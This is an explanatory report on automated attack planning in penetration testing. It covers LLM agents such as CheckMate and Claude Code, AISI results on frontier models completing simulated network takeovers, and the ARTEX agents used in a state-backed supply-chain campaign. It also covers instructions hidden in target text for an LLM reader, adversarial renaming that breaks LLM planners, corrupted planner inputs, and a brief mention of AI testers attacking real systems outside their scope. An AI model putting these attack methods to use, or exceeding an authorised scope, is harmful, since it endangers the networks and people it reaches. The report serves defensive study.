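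One target was an old version of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. CheckMate scanned all the ports, checked the exact version through the program's web page, and ran a matching exploit. Claude Code took 26 steps. It scanned the first 100 ports, then the first 1,000, then a list of common ones before it found the right port. It then spent a long time on two less suitable exploits.

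Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of improving Claude Code. One version could search a database of more than 14,000 specialised tools. The other kept its plan in a structured file and updated the file after each command, much as the systems with trees do. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest. This suggests that the symbolic planner is better than a plan the LLM maintains itself. However, CheckMate also had the command templates, which may account for some of the savings.

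A bigger limitation is that each Vulhub target is a single application. A symbolic planner should be most valuable in a long attack across several machines, where an early discovery may matter 20 steps later. The test included no such attacks, so it provides little evidence of how useful the planner would be on a company's network.

### Longer attacks by newer models

Sonnet 4.5 is also no longer a good guide to what LLMs can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests newer models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

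Models had improved greatly on AISI's shorter tasks. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest of these tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more. Both models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write.

The attacks on whole networks used up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks the models would do better with more. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports no sign of a limit. It describes the relationship between computing and progress as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same amount of progress.

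AISI's networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) adds some evidence about defences. It tested LLM agents on web applications and internal company networks. The agents completed a substantial part of the tests, and some changed their attacks to get past the defences on individual machines.

### Does an explicit planner still help?

Mythos Preview's results show that an LLM agent can carry out a long attack without a symbolic planner like CheckMate's. A planner might still help, since even the best model failed in 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and CheckMate's clearest advantages over Claude Code were its consistency and lower cost. Testing this directly would require running the same recent model on such a network with and without a planner, which AISI didn't do.

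The largest comparison of LLM systems for penetration testing gives only indirect evidence of what language models add to attack planning. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, ran 13 open-source systems and two general programming agents on the same set of web security challenges. The main comparison used a single model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, so that differences in scores would reflect the systems' designs. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 records of the tests.

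The two programming agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, had only simple instructions but scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised systems. Systems with several cooperating agents weren't consistently better than those with one. Extra information often lowered scores. Removing the knowledge base raised LuaN1aoAgent's score from 83 to 90 and Cruiser's from 42 to 57. The knowledge bases had supplied information that didn't fit the target, and the agents had followed it.

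These findings are a reason not to assume that more structure is better. But Peng and colleagues compare lists, trees and graphs, usually maintained by an LLM, rather than symbolic planners that check preconditions. Some of their other findings favour keeping an explicit list of facts. In a challenge that required combining several vulnerabilities, only about one run in six completed the chain, and systems with an explicit memory were better at keeping the information they needed. A better planner wouldn't have prevented every failure. In another challenge, about 57% of runs identified the right published vulnerability but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

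A symbolic planner is therefore probably no longer necessary for a capable attack, though it may still make one cheaper and more predictable. It also helps the system's owner, however strong the model is. The owner can check the list of facts afterwards to see why CheckMate treated a step as possible. The owner can also remove actions from the planner's list of actions, a useful precaution after the 2026 incidents in which AI testers attacked real systems. Removing actions isn't a complete safeguard, because an LLM agent still carries out the plan with real tools.

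### ARTEX in real attacks

ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing system that appeared in July 2026, uses an LLM as its planner and works with any LLM. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARTEX's "planner" agents divide an attack into steps and its "worker" agents carry them out. Criminals and spies can use such agents even if they don't work every time.

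Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an October campaign to Storm-0940, the company's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group first tried to guess passwords, without success. According to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), the group made more than 151,000 failed attempts in four days on 327 accounts at eight organisations, with a peak of 2,900 a minute.

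The next day, the group targeted customers of ConnectWise, whose backup service had access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. Using stolen credentials for that service, the attackers reached more than 2,250 customer environments. In some of them, the agents then explored the user directory, changed applications' credentials so they could return later, and altered privileged roles. Microsoft didn't disclose how many customers the attackers had compromised. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that most of the campaign's targeting failed, but in several cases the attackers gained privileged access in less than three hours.

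The campaign seems to have relied more on speed and scale than on clever planning. The crucial access came from stolen credentials, and the agents could then try similar steps on thousands of customers at once. The password guessing was crude. Greig reports that nearly 98% of the responses were account-lockout notices, so the attackers kept trying accounts they couldn't have entered even with the right password. A planner that recorded which accounts were locked would have stopped trying them.

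On October 8, ARTEX's developer announced the end of public updates because people were misusing it, but they could keep using the copies they had. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had listed six groups that had used it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet.

### Text from the target

An LLM that can read anything on a network may be misled by what someone has planted there. In Core Security's system, a machine could report a false version number, but the translation program would treat whatever it received as a value in a particular field. An LLM perceptor takes in whole web pages, files and error messages. Whoever controls the target can write these, and may set up a decoy or hide instructions for the LLM in the text.

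The danger depends partly on where the plan is kept. If the LLM plans in text, text from the target enters the same record as the owner's instructions and the plan. In CheckMate, the perceptor first reduces the target's text to facts of a few fixed kinds, such as an application's name or a password, so a sentence on a web page can't add a new action to the domain model. The sentence may still influence the executor, which is also an LLM agent and may read the target's output as it works.

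The perceptor can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it. In the challenges that Peng and colleagues used, an agent proves its success by finding a secret string, or "flag". Eight of the 13 specialised systems reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking some encoded text for the real one. The problem persisted with stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. An agent that makes this mistake in a real test may stop early and report a break-in that never happened.

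A symbolic planner can't detect such an error. CheckMate's published algorithm only adds facts to the state, so a false one stays there for the rest of the test. If the web server in the small network shows an old version number after a repair, CheckMate may waste time on an exploit that can't work. If the server shows a new version number but still has the flaw, the right exploit may never appear on the list. CheckMate would then try its other actions and, if they all failed, report that the task has no solution.

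## Where do an attack planner's inputs come from, and what follows if they are false?

A planner treats every line of its two input files as true. If a company uses the planner's output to decide what to repair, a false line can leave a real attack route open, which makes the planner's robustness a security matter. An intruder may have planted the false line, but Vallati and Chrpa point out that careless modelling can do the same damage.

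### Who can change what

In the small network, the hop from the web server (W) to the workstation (A) depends on two lines of the problem model: W is connected to A, and A has flaw X. In a real network, someone has to establish which programs A runs, which versions of them have known flaws, whether an exploit exists, and what that exploit gives the attacker. The answers come from different places:

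| Input | Usual source | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and versions | A scan | Anyone who controls a scanned machine |
| Connections | Firewall settings, a hand-written file | Administrators, or an intruder with access to their files |
| Flaws and affected versions | The US National Vulnerability Database | Whoever reports the flaw, and the database's analysts |
| Exploits | A commercial or open-source library | The library's authors and contributors |
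| Preconditions and effects | An LLM that reads descriptions | Whoever wrote the descriptions; the LLM may also misread them |
| Goal and scope | The owner's instructions | Whoever writes or changes them |

An error in one source can spread to others. Tulla and colleagues link each product to its known flaws, and each flaw to exploits, using a collection that combines several public databases. GPT-4o then labels an exploit using its description, the descriptions of the flaws and the list of affected products. Severity ratings in the vulnerability database help determine which privileges the exploit requires. One wrong database entry can therefore change which machines an action works on and what it needs beforehand.

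The goal and scope are easy to overlook because no program produces them. If someone enters the workstation (A) as the goal instead of the database (D), the planner correctly returns 20, and the company learns nothing about its customer records. The contract for the test might also exclude A because another firm manages it. If the modeller therefore leaves A out, the minimum attack cost for D rises from 30 to 50. The omission is not a mistake, but an intruder could still go through A.

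### Four wrong answers

The cheapest real attack on the small network costs 30. Four kinds of error each give the company a different wrong answer:

| Error in the model | Planner's answer |
|---|---|
| The hop from W to A is missing | An attack that costs 50 |
| The hops from W to A and from W to D are missing | No attack |
| There is a false hop from the internet (I) to D, at a cost of 5 | An attack that costs 5 and fails |
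| The model is far too large | No answer in time |

With the first error, the company still knows that an attack exists, but the error does more harm when the company chooses its repairs. In the false model, the only route to the database is the direct one, so the firewall rule that takes two days of work seems to stop every attack. The company adds the rule, runs the planner again and finds no attack, but an intruder can still go through the workstation at a cost of 30.

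The second error creates this false assurance immediately. The model is now the same as it would be if the company had repaired A and added the firewall rule, so even an unsolvability certificate wouldn't reveal the error. This is the best result for an intruder, because nothing prompts the company to look further. It might also suit an administrator who wants to avoid the work, or a supplier whose product has the flaw.

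The third error is the easiest to discover if someone tries the attack. The tester loses some time, perhaps sets off an alarm, deletes the hop and plans again. But many owners use the plan only as a guide to repairs. Hoffmann writes that inaccurate hints waste security officers' time, and here they could do more harm by discouraging useful repairs. Repairing A and adding the firewall rule would take three days and stop every real attack. In the false model the attack from the internet remains, at a cost of 5, so those repairs seem useless. Only repairing D, which takes four days, appears to help. A company with only three days available would do nothing, which again helps the intruder.

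An oversized model can exhaust the planner's time or memory, for instance if it lists thousands of nonexistent machines and the planner grounds its actions for all of them. Vallati and Chrpa's hypothetical attacker slows the planner in this way without changing its plans. The delay helps anyone who needs the network to stay untested for longer. The company knows that it has no answer, unless its software displays "no plan found" when the planner has merely run out of time.

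### What a scan misses

Scanners make errors even when no adversary interferes. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Vulnerability Scanning* (2011), Holm, Sommestad and colleagues ran seven scanners on a network of 28 machines whose flaws they knew. The scanners were useful when they could log in to the machines, but they still didn't find all the flaws. They were more accurate on Windows than on Linux. Scanners have changed since then, so the experiment is better evidence that they miss flaws than of how many a current one would miss.

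Even a low error rate can matter a great deal to a planner. Suppose a scanner detects flaw X on each vulnerable machine with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. There are three possible results for the small network:

- The scanner detects the flaw on all three machines, with a probability of 0.9³ = 73%. The planner gives the right answer, 30.
- It misses only the flaw on A, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8%. The planner's answer is 50.
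- It misses the flaw on W, on D or on both, with a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The planner finds no attack.

A scanner that is right nine times out of ten would wrongly clear this network almost one time in five. A network with more routes would be wrongly cleared less often, because the planner could still find another way in. Scanning again would help only if the misses are random, because a scanner that doesn't recognise a program will miss it again.

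### The state of the vulnerability database

Even a perfect scan only shows which software versions a machine runs. To find out whether a version has a flaw, many tools rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST maintains. Researchers and software companies first report flaws to a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one an identifier. The NVD copies new entries within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). Analysts then "enrich" the entries, which NIST says includes adding a severity rating and a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions.

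A planner that relies on the NVD can't match a flaw to a machine without the product statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that analysts write these statements by hand and spend most of their time on them. Even large software companies have struggled with the required format, so analysts have to redo the statements those companies send. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also wrote product statements for some months, but it stopped in December 2024, partly because they took so long to write, leaving NIST as the only government source.

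NIST has fallen far behind in enriching vulnerability entries. Its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. In early June of that year, about 13,000 entries were waiting, and when 2025 ended the backlog was more than 27,000. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry (NIST, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), it now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical.

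NIST also moved the backlogged entries from before March 1, 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". They are still in the database, but analysts will return to them only as resources allow, so the official backlog can shrink without anyone analyzing them. Jericho (2026) calls the published numbers a shell game in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*.

New flaws are arriving much faster than in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13. Another count puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year. At that pace, a full year's work would cover only 42% of the CVEs VulnCheck had counted by mid-November.

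The share of new CVEs whose severity NIST rates has fallen even further, from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026, according to calculations in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Part of this fall is deliberate, since NIST no longer routinely rates flaws that the submitter has already rated. The figure also leaves out product statements, so it doesn't measure how many flaws a planner would miss.

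The gaps matter less if no attacker can use the flaws. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and NIST prioritises those. But the inspector general's office examined 226 flaws that CISA had listed as exploited and that NIST had not yet analysed. For 34% of them, NIST took longer than one weekday, the office's own standard for prompt work. NIST gives no such priority to flaws that have exploits nobody has noticed an attacker using. The libraries include those exploits too, and a planner could combine them into an attack if it could match them to machines.

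NIST and CISA are both trying to improve the data. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on automating the database, and in September, CISA set out a framework for better CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### Entries that are complete but wrong

An enriched entry can also contain errors. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) compared the NVD's product and version data with the written reports on nearly 80,000 CVEs. Only about 60% of the reports matched the database exactly, though in some cases the written report may be the one at fault. An error in the database can make a planner's model miss a real hop, if too few versions are listed, or include one that doesn't exist, if too many are.

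The severity ratings are less consistent than their precise format suggests. At the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, two specialists separately rated each of 69 flaws, and their full ratings matched for only 8 (12%). Full agreement is a strict test, because all eight components of a rating must match. If the components were independent, agreement of about 76% on each would produce the same result. NIST responded that its own analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks all its scores.

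But a planner may depend on a single component of a flaw's rating. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026) compares VulnCheck's ratings with NIST's own and reports 84.4% agreement. VulnCheck rated one flaw as requiring no privileges, but NIST changed this to low privileges because an attacker who works on the machine itself usually already has an account there. In a planning model, this change turns a step with no requirements into one for which the attacker must first get an account.

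### Labels from a language model

GPT-4o labelled 69% of Tulla and colleagues' test exploits completely correctly. The chains in their larger networks averaged 6.9 exploits. If the errors were independent, all the labels in a chain of seven would be correct only 7% of the time (0.69⁷). But many such errors wouldn't stop the chain from working. For example, if an exploit gives the attacker root access but is labelled as giving only high privileges, the next step will still work.

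The direction of a labeling error also matters. When Tulla and colleagues changed every exploit that gives low privileges so that it gave high ones, the planner found the same 13 chains. Overstating privileges therefore created no false attacks in these networks, whereas the test with restricted privileges had shown that understating them could hide real attacks. Anyone unsure of a label should probably choose the higher level.

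A current model would probably read the descriptions better than GPT-4o. But the privileges that an exploit gives often depend on how the owner has set up the program, which the descriptions don't cover, so any LLM would also need facts about the particular machine.

### Invented threat reports

Planners that take their actions from text are also exposed to deliberate falsehoods. Much threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and the flaws they use, circulates publicly as text. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on such text and then had it turn opening sentences into fake reports. Professional threat hunters were as likely to believe the fake reports as the real ones.

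The researchers also fed the fake reports to a system that builds a database of security facts from text, and it then gave wrong answers to questions about those facts. A current LLM could presumably write much more convincing fakes than GPT-2, although security staff can also use one to check reports.

Ranade and colleagues didn't test a planner, but a fake report could easily reach one. AURORA's actions, for example, come from an LLM that reads the documentation of attack tools. Documentation for an invented tool could add an action that doesn't work, which would produce the third error, the attack that fails. A tester who tried the tool in a lab would soon notice the problem.

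A false report that an update repairs flaw X is more dangerous. If the company has installed the update on A, someone may delete the flaw from the model, which also removes the hop from W to A. This error is harder to notice because a tester who follows the plan has no reason to try an attack that isn't in it.

### Would an attacker bother?

Someone who can edit the planner's files on the company's own computer could probably do more damage there in other ways. An intruder might gain more from copying the files than from changing them, because the correct files describe the network's known weaknesses and a planner can turn them into a route to the database in seconds. Protecting the planner separately achieves little against an attacker with that much access.

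The objection is much weaker for inputs that come from outside. Anyone can publish a false report without breaking into anything. An intruder who has captured only the web server may have no access to the planner, but can control how that server answers a scan. A false version number on W would remove the first hop of every attack.

A false input can also help an intruder beyond its immediate effect. A company that believes the workstation is safe may leave it unrepaired for months, and an intruder who loses access during that time can get back in the same way.

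Still, the evidence for accidental errors is much stronger than the evidence for deliberate ones. Vallati and Chrpa call their attacker "a narrative ploy" for exposing the weaknesses of planners, and Ranade and colleagues used their own system. A false entry in a public database would be a clumsy way to attack one company, since thousands of other users could notice it. Most owners are probably more likely to suffer from an old scan or a missing product statement than from sabotage. Administrators can catch a false version number, whether it came from the scanner or an intruder, by comparing the scan with their own records of what they installed on W.

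## How far can a small edit to the model slow a planner down?

Comparing the model with the company's own records can catch a false fact, but not an edit that gives the planner more work while leaving the description of the network accurate. Vallati and Chrpa study such edits. Their hypothetical attacker can change the planner's input files but wants the planner to keep returning correct plans, only more slowly. The attacker avoids making the task unsolvable or crashing the program, because either would prompt someone to look at the files.

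Someone maintaining a model in a text editor can accidentally make the same edits by changing one action and forgetting a related one, or by leaving in objects the task no longer needs.

### Plan equivalence

Let $P$ be the original planning task and $P'$ the edited one. The two are plan equivalent if, for every sequence of actions $\pi$,

$$\pi \text{ is a plan for } P \iff \pi \text{ is a plan for } P'$$

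A weaker relation is plan dominance. $P$ is plan dominant over $P'$ if every plan for $P'$ is also a plan for $P$, though $P$ may have others. Deleting the hop from the web server (W) to the workstation (A) in the small network makes the original plan dominant over the edited version, because the deletion removes one route to the database and adds none. Vallati and Chrpa's attacker avoids such edits because the resulting plans can look odd. In their example, a delivery company's plans suddenly use only one of its trucks, which an expert would soon question.

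Checking the finished plan doesn't reveal a plan-equivalent edit. A plan validator steps through the plan, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, and checks that the final state contains the goal. Every plan for the edited task passes, even if the validator uses the original files. Only the planning time changes, and a plan doesn't record that. Vallati and Chrpa ran this check on the plans from their experiments, using a validator called VAL, to confirm that their edits had done no other damage.

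A company that still has the original files could find the edit by comparing them with the edited ones line by line. This is harder when a program rewrites the problem model after every scan, because many lines change each time.

### Three ways to add useless work

The simplest edit adds objects that the task doesn't need. Suppose someone adds a fifth host, E, to the small network, and the model contains no facts about it. The only action, `compromise`, needs a connection between its two hosts, so it can never involve E. In general, unused objects leave the plans unchanged if every variable of each action appears in that action's preconditions. But `compromise` now has 5 × 5 = 25 ground versions instead of 16. The planner should discard the nine new ones before the search, so most of the extra work is in grounding.

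Another edit adds an action that can never apply. In Gripper, a standard planning domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. A ball is either in a room or in a gripper, so an action that requires the same ball to be in both can never apply. Two facts that can never be true together are called "mutex" (mutually exclusive). A planner that detects the conflict can drop the action before the search. Otherwise it has to consider all the action's ground versions as it searches.

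The most damaging edit adds an action that the planner can take but that leads to a dead end. In Gripper, one such action has the robot let go of a ball without putting it in any room, so the ball disappears. No plan can include this action, but the planner may not detect that until it has tried the action, so the edit slows the search as well as grounding.

Vallati and Chrpa made the faulty action worse by merging it with the robot's ordinary move, so that a single step loses the ball and takes the robot to another room. The merged action has an extra variable, which increases the number of ground versions. With one robot, 20 balls and 10 rooms, the three normal Gripper actions have 100 + 400 + 400 = 900 ground versions. The merged action adds 20 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 4,000, making the task more than five times as large. A heuristic that ignores what actions make false also rates the merged action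 as a shortcut, because it counts the move and the free gripper as progress and leaves out the lost ball.

### What unused objects cost

Vallati and Chrpa tested five planners that work in very different ways. LAMA had won the 2008 competition. LPG improves a rough plan through partly random changes, and Madagascar translates the task into logical formulas. Probe tries quick runs towards the goal, and Dual-BFWS favours states that contain something new. The five domains were Gripper, Barman (mixing drinks), Childsnack (making sandwiches), Floortile (painting tiles) and Spanner (tightening nuts). Each domain had 20 randomly generated tasks, and planners were limited to 300 seconds and 4 GB of memory per task.

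In the first test, the researchers added 10% more objects of each type, or one object if a type had fewer than ten. They added no rooms in Gripper, because the robot can move to a room that no fact mentions, which would have created new plans. The average planning time changed as follows:

| Planner | Barman | Childsnack | Floortile | Gripper | Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-BFWS | +4.3% | +1.0% | +33.4% | −6.1% | +48.7% |
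| LAMA | +16.4% | – | 0.0% | +2.5% | +0.2% |
| LPG | +6.4% | +56.6% | +2.0% | +3.7% | +5.8% |
| Madagascar | +15.3% | +0.9% | +3.4% | +7.8% | +25.2% |
| Probe | +0.2% | – | 0.0% | +1.5% | +0.6% |

LAMA and Probe solved no Childsnack tasks. In 17 of the other 23 cases, the time changed by less than 8%. The largest increase was 56.6%, for LPG on Childsnack, but this is only about 12 seconds, because LPG normally took about 21 seconds on the Childsnack tasks it could solve. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because LPG makes random choices and Vallati and Chrpa report no repeated runs.

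Dual-BFWS discarded all the facts about the unused objects before the search, but the extra objects still changed the order in which it explored the states. This made it much slower in Spanner and slightly faster in Gripper. Vallati and Chrpa suspect that loading the objects altered the planner's internal data structures, and that the changes remained after the objects were removed.

### What one bad action costs

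A single dead-end action did far more harm. The table shows how many times longer the planners took on average, with the change in the number of tasks solved in brackets:

| Planner | Barman | Childsnack | Floortile | Gripper | Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-BFWS | 2.3 (−20%) | 1.4 (0%) | 11.1 (−5%) | 1.1 (−25%) | 1.5 (0%) |
| LAMA | 2.1 (0%) | – | 1.1 (0%) | 6.5 (−10%) | 1.4 (0%) |
| LPG | 6.4 (0%) | 11.9 (−25%) | 3.6 (0%) | 34.4 (−35%) | 1.1 (0%) |
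| Madagascar | 1.2 (−10%) | 5.8 (−6.7%) | 2.4 (0%) | 3.4 (−50%) | 4.2 (−20%) |
| Probe | 3.7 (−5%) | – | 2.1 (0%) | 3.5 (−40%) | 1.4 (0%) |

The worst slowdown was LPG's in Gripper, from about 3 seconds to 107. Madagascar lost half of its Gripper tasks. (The percentages seem to be relative to the tasks a planner solved before the edit, since 6.7% is one task in 15 and can't be a whole number of tasks out of 20.)

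The averages understate the harm because they include only tasks that the planner solved both with and without the edit. Dual-BFWS appears to have been only 1.1 times slower in Gripper, but that figure excludes a quarter of the tasks it solved without the edit.

The number of extra ground actions did not predict the delay well. In Spanner, LAMA had to consider 6.4 times as many actions but took only 1.4 times as long. Merging two actions did increase the delay. When the researchers repeated the Barman test with a simple faulty action instead of a merged one, LPG's slowdown fell from 6.4 times to 2.3 times, and Probe's fell from 3.7 times to 1.4 times.

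In most domains, the planners removed actions that could never apply, with little delay. Gripper was the exception, because most planners did not detect that a ball can't be in a room and in a gripper at once. LPG took 16.1 times as long, and Probe solved 40% fewer tasks. Madagascar removed the useless action, but this took so much more time and memory that it solved 30% fewer tasks.

Vallati and Chrpa put each dead-end action at the top of the domain model because earlier research suggested that planners try actions listed early more often. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) cites a 2002 experiment in which changing the order of actions and preconditions alone affected planners' performance. Part of the slowdown may therefore come from the added action's position. An attacker could also change the planning time just by reordering what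 is already in the file.

The attacker had also hoped for worse plans, but the added actions had no significant effect on plan quality.

A two-minute delay hardly matters in a monthly test, but slowdowns matter more when another program runs the planner many times, as in mitigation analysis. If an analysis needs 1,000 attack plans at a tenth of a second each, planning takes 100 seconds. At LPG's worst slowdown, it would take 57 minutes, well over the half-hour limit that Backes and colleagues set for each of their problems.

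### Would this work on an attack planner?

None of the five domains came from security. Vallati and Chrpa chose domains that met the conditions for their edits and had a program for generating random tasks. Suitable security domains did exist, including Bob's office and Caldera, which is based on MITRE's program and was used in the 2018 planning competition. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes Caldera as a cybersecurity domain that is hard to ground and in which actions never make a fact false. Dual-BFWS tied for the highest score on it in the contest for satisficing planners.

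They expect more damage in real applications, where models are usually more complicated than in competitions. For attack planning, this is plausible for grounding but doubtful for dead ends.

Unused hosts could slow planning in Core Security's model without changing the plans, because every variable in the actions that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues published appears in a precondition, and a host without any facts can't satisfy one. Adding 10% more hosts to their largest network would raise it from 480 machines to 528, and an action with two host variables would then have 21% more possible versions (528² instead of 480²). Their planners' time and memory grew faster than the number of machines, and that network already nearly filled the available memory, so even a small addition could keep a planner from finding a plan. However, they measured machines with complete descriptions, and a planner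 can discard an empty one much earlier.

A short program could also find an empty host easily, though a person may overlook it among hundreds of similar names, as Vallati and Chrpa point out. Every real machine in the model has an operating system and a network, so the program would only need to list the hosts that don't.

A dead-end action would stand out more. Core Security's published actions never delete a fact by making it false, and a solvable task without deletions can't have dead ends. If a plan works from a state $s$, it also works from any state $s'$ with $s \subseteq s'$, because every fact the plan needs is still there. The attacker only gains facts, so any plan that worked at the start will work at every later point. To create a dead end, the edit has to add a deletion, which would be the only one in the file. Anyone who knows that the model should contain none can search for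 it.

Vallati and Chrpa's recipe also requires the goal to mention every object of the type that the action destroys, as Gripper's goal mentions every ball. This requirement is hard to meet in attack planning, where a plan often has a single target. If an action in the small network could crash any machine, a plan could crash the workstation and still reach the database by the direct route. The action could therefore appear in a valid plan and reveal the edit.

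These protections disappear if the owner wants a more realistic model, in which exploits can crash their targets. One more deletion would look normal among many such exploits.

An added action that can never apply would usually be harmless in Core Security's model. For example, an exploit might require a machine to run Windows and Solaris at once, but the model treats operating systems as fixed facts, so the planner can reject the exploit without any search. An added action with many variables could still slow the planner during grounding. If it had nine variables, as one legitimate action in Bob's office does, and ten possible objects for each, it would have a billion ground versions. Good planners avoid building most of these, but the Caldera domain was hard to ground even without sabotage.

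Vallati and Chrpa also measured only how long it takes to find a plan, but a defender often wants proof that no plan exists. Core Security's kind of model suits this task too. The planner can keep adding every fact that any action could make true, without removing any, until nothing new appears. If the target still isn't among the facts, no attack exists in the model. A dead-end action that adds no new facts can't change this result, because the method ignores deletions.

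### One extra fact in Caldera

In *Towards Causal Models for Adversary Distractions*, Alford and Applebaum (2021) repeated the idea on the Caldera domain, but for the opposite purpose. They wanted to know whether a network's defender could delay an intruder's planner.

In this domain, an intruder already has a foothold in a Windows network and uses stolen credentials to move to every other machine. The model has 8 actions and 30 kinds of facts, of which a defender could control 14. Alford and Applebaum chose a task with 6 machines and 12 users, which the planner Fast Downward normally solved in about 6.7 seconds. In each trial, they added one random fact about existing objects and ran the planner again, with 30 to 50 trials for each kind of fact:

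| Added fact | Average seconds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A user is an administrator on a machine | 42.3 | 229.2 |
| A credential belongs to a user | 14.2 | 37.4 |
| Name of a Windows domain | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| A machine has a stored credential | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Ten other kinds | 6.2 to 6.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Ten of the 14 kinds of added fact had no effect. For the extra administrator, the standard deviation is more than five times the average, so a few trials must have taken far longer than the others. The two figures would fit 40 trials with hardly any delay and one with a delay of about 25 minutes. In that case, a randomly chosen fact would almost never help the defender, but someone who could test additions on a copy of the model and keep the one that slowed the planner most could cause a delay much longer than the average.

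The extra Windows domain had a smaller but very regular effect. Most actions need information about the domain, so the planner has to consider both possibilities from the start.

These edits aren't plan equivalent, because an extra administrator or stored credential makes new actions possible that the planner may use. If the added fact is false, a plan that relies on it can fail on the real network, which would expose the edit. The new actions may also shorten the plan. Alford and Applebaum found it notable that information that should make the attack easier could slow the planner down. The task had a solution in every trial, so this experiment doesn't measure how long the planner takes to rule out an attack either.

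### New names for the same task

Names are arbitrary to a symbolic planner, so replacing "connected" with another word throughout both files leaves the task's plans the same, apart from the names. The same edit can be very harmful to a language model that plans in text.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent confusing names for the actions, facts and objects in simple tasks. It received a reward when another model failed to plan with them. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. These are the success rates:

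| Model and method | Original names | Random words | Trained names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, plan in one step | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini, plan in one step | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, sees the result of each action | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1, writes code to find the plan | 98% | 93% | 3% |

In the last row, DeepSeek-R1 had to restate the task as an optimisation problem and write code to solve it. Leaving the search to a program didn't help, presumably because the model had already misinterpreted the task. An LLM that prepares the input for a planner could make the same mistake.

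The effect varied. In the simpler task of walking to an object, the version of the agent that saw the result of each action still succeeded 92% of the time with the trained names. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini date from 2025, so current models may handle the changes better. Obadinma and Zhu also did not try to hide the changes, which an administrator would notice at a glance.

In the same experiments, the researchers found a partial remedy by asking DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the strange names meant. It usually could, and it then planned well with its own translation. A validator would also catch most of the damage here, because the typical result was a plan that didn't reach the goal.

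### Repairs

Vallati and Chrpa recommend that planners examine the model more thoroughly before grounding it. Planners could look for invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever actions the planner takes, such as "each ball is in at most one place". The program DISCOPLAN could find invariants as early as 2000, but most ready-to-use planners didn't include such techniques.

A method that fits the Gripper edits closely appeared a few months after their paper. Fišer (2020), in *Lifted Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups and Pruned Grounding of Classical Planning Problems*, looks for sets of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. A set $M$ qualifies if at most one of its facts is true in the initial state and every action $a$ satisfies

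$$|M \cap add(a)| \le |M \cap pre(a) \cap del(a)|$$

This means that an action can add a fact from $M$ only if it requires and removes another one. For a ball in Gripper, $M$ consists of every fact that places it in a room or in a gripper. The planner can then discard two kinds of action during grounding:

- If an action requires two facts from $M$ at once, it can never apply.
- If an action requires and removes a fact from $M$ without adding another, and the goal contains a fact from $M$, it leads to a dead end.

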